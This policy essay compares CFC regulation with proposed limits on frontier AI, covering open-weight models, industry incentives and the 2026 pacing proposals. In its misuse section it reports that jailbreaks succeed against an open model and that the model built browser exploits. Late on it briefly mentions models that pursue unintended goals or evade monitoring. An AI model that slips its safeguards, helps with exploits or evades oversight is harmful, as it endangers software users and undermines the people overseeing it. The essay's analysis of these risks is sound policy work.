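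Hardware matters far more when someone wants to run many thousands of copies of a model at once, for instance to replace a company's staff or attack a whole country's networks. Control over chips would still limit such uses after a model's release, but not a single determined attempt. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at the 32-step simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, this cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek V4 did not get as far as the other two, but a user could afford many more attempts with it for the same money.

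The amount of hardware also falls quickly as methods improve, because smaller models catch up with larger ones:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | H100s that hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 19 |
| The example above | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 |
| A small model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 |

GLM-5.3 is about a ninth the size of Kimi K3, which came out a few weeks earlier, yet in October it was the best open-weight model in cybersecurity. Its weights would fill two H100s, so a user would want a third for working space.

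The smallest model in the table fits on a good gaming graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models of that size were a year or less behind the leading models. If this still holds, a capability that appears in a closed model today will be available on a rented server in about six months and on a gaming computer in about a year. The estimate may be too short for cybersecurity, because Epoch's comparison used general benchmarks, and open models are further behind on long simulated attacks than on short exercises. Even a delay of two or three years would be much shorter than the decade China had to close its CFC plants.

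### What open release is good for

Users lost little from the end of CFC releases once they had substitutes, but ending the release of model weights would take away several benefits, listed by AISI, that closed models do not offer. A hospital or ministry can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and can adapt it to a specialised task. The supplier cannot alter or withdraw the model, so a company can safely build a product on it. Researchers who study how models work internally, including some at AISI, need the weights.

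Open models are also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The gap was wider between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4, which cost $12.50 and $0.28.

Prices are low partly because the companies that run open models compete with each other. When 26 companies sell access to the same weights, as happened with GLM-5.3 Flash within weeks, none can charge much more than the others. Open models also give customers an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, which together take about 60 per cent of the industry's revenue. People who worry about a few private companies controlling a powerful technology therefore have good reason to want open release. But the concentration they want to break up also makes it easier for a government to restrict dangerous models. This conflict hardly arose for CFCs, because few people thought the public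 needed more CFC makers.

### Evidence of misuse

Tests leave little doubt that open models will assist with harmful work. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but outsiders have reached similar conclusions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, in offensive hacking or in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

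A model may be willing to comply with a request but unable to carry it out. In October, Epoch AI tested capability using fixes to the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Users could not protect themselves by updating, because the update did not exist yet.

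The damage this has caused outside the laboratory is harder to estimate. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long defended open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open in April. GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers comparable, had been downloadable for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. A series of serious software flaws and break-ins followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert nervously concludes that he was mostly not wrong. An attacker who can break into Firefox still has to lure victims to a prepared website and do something with the files, so an attack can fail at several stages. Lambert concedes that "fine" was a poor word for a period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software, at great expense.

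Lambert is right that a working exploit is only part of an attack. But the absence of visible harm in the first month is weaker evidence, because nobody keeps records of what private copies do. Anthropic can search its logs when it suspects a customer is a criminal, but Z.ai has no logs from machines it does not run. Any count of known cases will therefore miss more misuse of open models than of closed ones. The surge in reported flaws does not prove harm either, because many of the reports come from defenders, who also use AI to look for flaws.

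In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to strengthen their defences. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve AI's hacking abilities for well-intentioned users.

### What governments can still close

Training sites are the nearest equivalent of a CFC plant. A large one draws as much power as a city and is easy to find, and closing it stops new frontier models from being trained there. Closing sites helps most before a dangerous capability exists. Afterwards, it only prevents further progress, and small groups can keep adapting the weights they already have.

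Governments can use hosting services to exert some control over models that are already public. Most customers of an open model pay a host by the token instead of downloading it, because that is much easier than buying eight H100s for about $240,000. A government can require hosts to check who their customers are, watch for attacks and drop a model that turns out to be dangerous. These rules would stop many casual offenders, but would do little about a criminal group with its own server or about hosts in countries without the rules. Controls on the CFC black market similarly reduced smuggling without ending it, but a model has to be smuggled only once, and CFC smugglers had to bring in every cylinder.

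A company, or a government with authority over it, can keep a model recallable only until the weights are published. Some developers already treat publication as a separate step. Z.ai began selling access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it first spent two weeks testing the model's safety with selected security companies. Moonshot waited a week and a half with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These pauses are short, since two weeks adds about 7 per cent to a lag of six or seven months, but they show that a developer can sell a model and learn how people misuse it while it can still withdraw it. A law could lengthen the pause or make publication depend on the test results. China's draft export controls would give its government such a power over the largest models.

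A rule on release would need to cover every developer with a dangerous model, in every country. In the 1990s a CFC maker that ignored the Montreal Protocol could do damage only in proportion to its output, and the treaty could succeed while India and China were still producing. But one company that publishes a model's weights can supply that model to the whole world, including countries whose developers agreed not to release theirs.

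## Whether a small number of producers makes agreement easier

DuPont fought limits on CFCs in 1975 and supported them in 1986. A few companies, led by DuPont, made America's CFCs in both years, so the number of producers cannot explain the change. Producers can act together more easily when there are few of them, but whether they support or oppose a limit depends on how it would affect their profits.

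### Olson's theory of small groups

The argument that a small number of producers can agree more easily has three premises: the firms can bargain directly, each can check whether the others keep their word, and each gets a large enough share of the gains from a limit to make the effort worthwhile.

The economist Mancur Olson explained the importance of shares in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Some benefits, such as a higher price or a favourable law, go to every member of a group, including those who did nothing to get them. A member will pay for such a benefit alone only if

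s × V > C

where V is the value of the benefit to the whole group, s is the member's share of it and C is the cost of getting it.

Suppose a law is worth $50 million to American CFC makers and lobbying for it costs $10 million. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), DuPont had 46 per cent of the American market. DuPont would gain $23 million, so it would lobby even if nobody helped. Racon, with 4 per cent, would gain about $2 million and leave the lobbying to DuPont. If the same law cost 40,000 CFC users $50 million in total, each would lose $1,250, too little to justify hiring a lobbyist.

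The number of firms also affects whether they keep an agreement. In a standard model of cartels, n equal firms share an industry's profit for as long as all of them observe a limit. A firm that breaks the limit takes the whole profit until the others notice, and then competition eliminates everyone's profit. Observing the limit pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and fifteen need 0.93. If cheating takes longer to discover, each period is longer and δ is lower, so an agreement is easiest to keep when the firms are few and can watch each other closely.

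Olson's theory also implies that having few producers makes agreement harder when a limit would hurt them. Olson thought business lobbies were powerful largely because many industries consist of a few big firms. The ozone layer protects billions of people, who are far too many to organise, while the cost of a limit on CFCs fell first on a few makers, who could easily organise to resist it.

### DuPont's resistance in the 1970s

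Maxwell and Briscoe describe a well-organised campaign by DuPont and other chemical companies, which put $3 million to $5 million into research on Rowland and Molina's theory after it was published in 1974. DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman estimated that CFC-related businesses contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont also promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

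The campaign failed to save aerosols, partly because customers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

The American aerosol ban then left American CFC makers with more capacity than they could use. They could not raise prices, which stayed flat for more than a decade after adjusting for inflation. They had also lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, while European makers, whose governments had rejected a ban, went on selling. Because the national ban had helped foreign competitors, American makers had good reason to want any further limits to apply to Europe as well.

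At first DuPont tried to prevent further limits on CFCs. When EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the rules to other uses, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought makers and users together to oppose the proposal. New rules soon became less likely because new scientific reports predicted much less ozone loss and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes.

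### What changed by 1986

| | 1975 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont's position in the United States | More than half of capacity | 46% of the market; HHI of the market 2,958 |
| Evidence of damage | A disputed theory | An ozone hole that nobody had predicted |
| Rules under discussion | A ban on CFCs in aerosols | Cuts in all uses; EPA officials spoke of 85% |
| CFC business | Growing | Overcapacity and thin profits |
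| Substitutes | None ready to sell | Several identified, at 5–10 times the price |
| DuPont's policy | Wait for more research | A worldwide limit on production |

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to calculate what growing CFC production would do to the ozone layer. They found significant ozone losses in almost every case they tested. Steed also thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont's management accepted their advice to hold production at its existing level and announced the new policy in September.

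The substitutes made this decision much easier. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were commodities that DuPont had to sell to large customers at a discount. The substitutes needed complex processes and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could make them and profit margins would be higher. At five times the price, DuPont could earn its old revenue from a fifth of the old volume. Customers would probably accept the increase, because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

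But the substitutes could not have produced the change alone. DuPont had identified several of them by the late 1970s and shelved them because nobody would pay more while CFCs were still on sale. Only a limit on CFCs could create a market for them, and there was little prospect of a limit before the ozone hole was discovered. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the political, scientific and economic pressures were all necessary. They relied partly on DuPont officials, who denied that expiring patents had influenced the decision and had reason to present it as a response to science.

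Europe's CFC industry also consisted of a few large firms, and they faced the same scientific evidence in the same year, but they still had spray-can customers to lose. They suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and agreed only to a limit that left room for growth. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* reports that Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

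The small number of producers did matter once DuPont changed its mind. When DuPont, the largest, left the opposition, governments no longer faced a united industry. One company's change of mind would have made little difference in a group of thousands. DuPont shifted again in March 1988, when it endorsed a complete phase-out less than a week after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere.

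DuPont could also afford to give up CFCs, which supplied only 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987. At Hoechst in West Germany the figure was 0.5 per cent. In 1989 Hoechst decided to end CFC production by 1995, and the German government then pressed the European Community to adopt the same date.

### Power over the schedule

DuPont supported a limit on CFCs, but preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years rather than the 10 years EPA wanted. It backed the Montreal Protocol's 50 per cent cut partly because American rules might have been stricter. Its support also depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

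Falkner argues that the chemical companies had "technological power", meaning they influenced the rules because they controlled the development of substitutes. Governments never seriously considered doing this research themselves, so they had to rely on the companies, and on industry experts on UNEP's technical panels, to judge how quickly CFCs could be phased out. When DuPont or Hoechst announced that an earlier phase-out date was possible, governments could demand it from everyone.

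Thirteen CFC makers pooled their safety tests of substitute chemicals in 1987 and 1988, the kind of cooperation Olson's theory predicts for a small group. But they competed fiercely to develop and sell the substitutes. DuPont spent over $45 million on them in 1989 alone, and smaller companies could not keep up.

The CFC producers used their influence to protect HCFCs, substitutes that still damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. In 1995 an expert panel found that industrialised countries could technically give up HCFCs by 2015, but at an unjustifiably high cost. Governments chose 2020, with another ten years for servicing existing equipment.

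This power ended where customers found their own alternatives. Electronics companies had called CFC-113 essential for cleaning circuit boards, and the chemical industry expected it to be the hardest CFC to replace. AT&T and others then developed cleaning methods that didn't use it, and some manufacturers changed their processes so that boards needed no cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, and the treaty's members could set earlier phase-out dates than the CFC producers had thought possible.

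### Market power under production permits

EPA enforced the treaty's limits by giving tradable permits to existing makers and importers free of charge. The FTC's economists supported tradable permits but warned that a large holder might leave some of them unused to raise the price. If production costs are ignored, this pays when

s > ε

where s is the holder's share of all permits and ε is the percentage by which CFC use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose that ε is 0.25, so that a 1 per cent cut in supply raises the price by 4 per cent. If DuPont left 1 per cent of all American permits unused, its sales would fall from 46 units to 45, but its revenue would rise from 46 to 45 × 1.04 = 46.8. Racon would lose about a fifth of its revenue by withholding the same amount.

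Hoarding would also keep out newcomers. Like EPA, the economists feared that valuable permits would give CFC producers a reason to delay introducing substitutes. They recommended that EPA auction the permits and consider taking back any that a company hoarded.

Their fear about substitutes did not obviously come true. DuPont raced ICI to sell the first replacement refrigerant, and in 1991 its executives encouraged EPA to end CFC production sooner. Each maker had more to lose if a competitor captured the new market than it could gain by selling scarce CFCs. Congress also taxed the extra profit from CFCs.

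### What AI companies would gain or lose

No AI company is in DuPont's position of 1986. Each group of companies would lose something from a limit on training more capable models, and only the developers have much to gain:

| Companies | Likely losses | Possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Growth that investors expect; their lead, if others continue | Longer sales of existing models, lower training costs, fewer newcomers |
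| Nvidia and other chip designers | Orders for training chips | Few, unless a treaty required special chips that only they could supply |
| TSMC and ASML | Some orders, though makers of phones and computers would use part of the capacity | Few |
| Cloud companies | Rent from training runs; the value of their investments in developers | More chips for running existing models; extra customers if only licensed data centres could host training |

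A CFC maker could give up 2 per cent of its revenue and sell its customers something else. OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their revenue from frontier models. A limit would be less drastic than a ban because they could go on selling existing models, but like the Chinese developers, they have no substitute to offer.

Cloud companies have mixed interests. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they profit from the developers' growth as well as from renting out chips. They could use chips freed from training to run AI models for customers, so a limit on training would cost them less than a limit on computing power.

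Nvidia has opposed the export controls on its chips, the only strict limits it has faced. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He argues that they hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and that the United States benefits when developers everywhere build on American chips. That spring the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 chips it could no longer sell in China.

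DuPont had a similar complaint after the aerosol ban, when US rules helped its foreign competitors, so it supported a rule that covered them too. Nvidia has much less reason to do so, because a worldwide limit on AI chips would reduce its main business and it has no substitute to sell. The most concentrated part of the AI industry is therefore not the part most likely to support a limit.

### The proposals of November and December 2026

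On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) exceeds human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that such limits are needed to keep people in control. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

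Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

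Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier in November. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token at a time. Its loss is the average of

−ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so both numbers fall as predictions improve. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. If that figure uses natural logarithms, it means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

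To set a common limit on training, the companies would first have to agree on how to measure it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem.

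Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit (reported in 凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

The main drawback of a limit on loss is that loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

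Kaplan also thinks developers could evade the limit at almost no cost by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but be no less intelligent. They still think a limit on perplexity would do some good, though less than other proposals for slowing development.

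Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models pursuing goals nobody intended. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a different kind of limit on the same day as Altman and Brockman. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) adds that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

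In *AI*, Parekh (2026) writes that Amodei wants a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the voluntary 14 days. The difference fits the idea that a company will accept a much stricter limit if its competitors have to observe it too, although Amodei calls the 14 days only a first step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Over six generations of models, it would add 84 days.

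Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delays to do much harm, but the rise is weak evidence of how they would react to a limit that seriously reduced growth.

### Bargaining and monitoring between rivals

These exchanges are some evidence that a few companies can bargain. Within two weeks, two fierce competitors had published figures they normally keep secret and discussed each other's ideas in public. But neither accepted the other's limit, and according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, getting all frontier developers to agree will probably be hard. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break competition law unless governments approved it.

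Monitoring is more difficult than it was for CFCs because an AI developer's measurements can show competitors what works, whereas a CFC maker that reported its output in tonnes told its competitors little about how to make CFCs more cheaply. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki, who acknowledged that the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

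METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company may want to hide. METR, an independent research group, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. Outside inspectors can reduce this problem by seeing the evidence without passing it on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations such access.

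The prospect of a decisive lead is a greater obstacle than secrecy. In the cartel model, two firms can keep an agreement if δ is at least 0.5. A CFC maker that expected the industry to continue might have had a δ of 0.95, enough for even fifteen firms to cooperate. Now suppose that two AI developers see a 50 per cent chance that whoever moves ahead in the next period will win permanently, for instance because its models learn to improve themselves. Future profit is then worth only half as much to each of them:

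δ = 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48

Even if there were only two companies, they would break the agreement. The probability is invented, and company heads who fear a catastrophe may care about more than profit. But if they believe someone will soon win the race, having few competitors is not enough to make them stop.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Critics accuse leading AI companies of regulatory capture, which here means steering regulation to protect themselves from smaller competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) responds that Anthropic has tried to put prudence ahead of profit, and that commercial incentives can drive companies to compete by taking more risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the danger depends on the safeguards each of them adopts. Altman and Brockman say they value competition because it gives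 people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

The charge has some force, but how much depends on the rule. A limit on the most capable models restricts the leaders first and lets others catch up, so it is unlikely to protect their lead. A requirement to prove safeguards is more likely to protect it, because much of the cost is the same for every company. If testing and monitoring cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue but 5 per cent of Moonshot's or DeepSeek's. A developer that publishes its weights could not meet a requirement to monitor every user, however much it spent.

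Safeguards are also the nearest thing in AI to DuPont's substitutes. Anthropic has tried to make safety something companies compete on, and it would gain from a rule requiring every company to provide what Anthropic already sells. That gain doesn't make the rule a bad one. DuPont wanted limits partly for the money, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that environmentalists look for alliances between "the green and the greedy".

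Producers' self-interest did the most damage in the details of the ozone rules, such as the long period in which HCFCs were still allowed. In AI rules, the comparable details would include who receives a licence to train frontier models, how much it costs and whether a newcomer can get one. The FTC's remedy of auctioning permits would suit AI less well, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could outbid almost everyone else.
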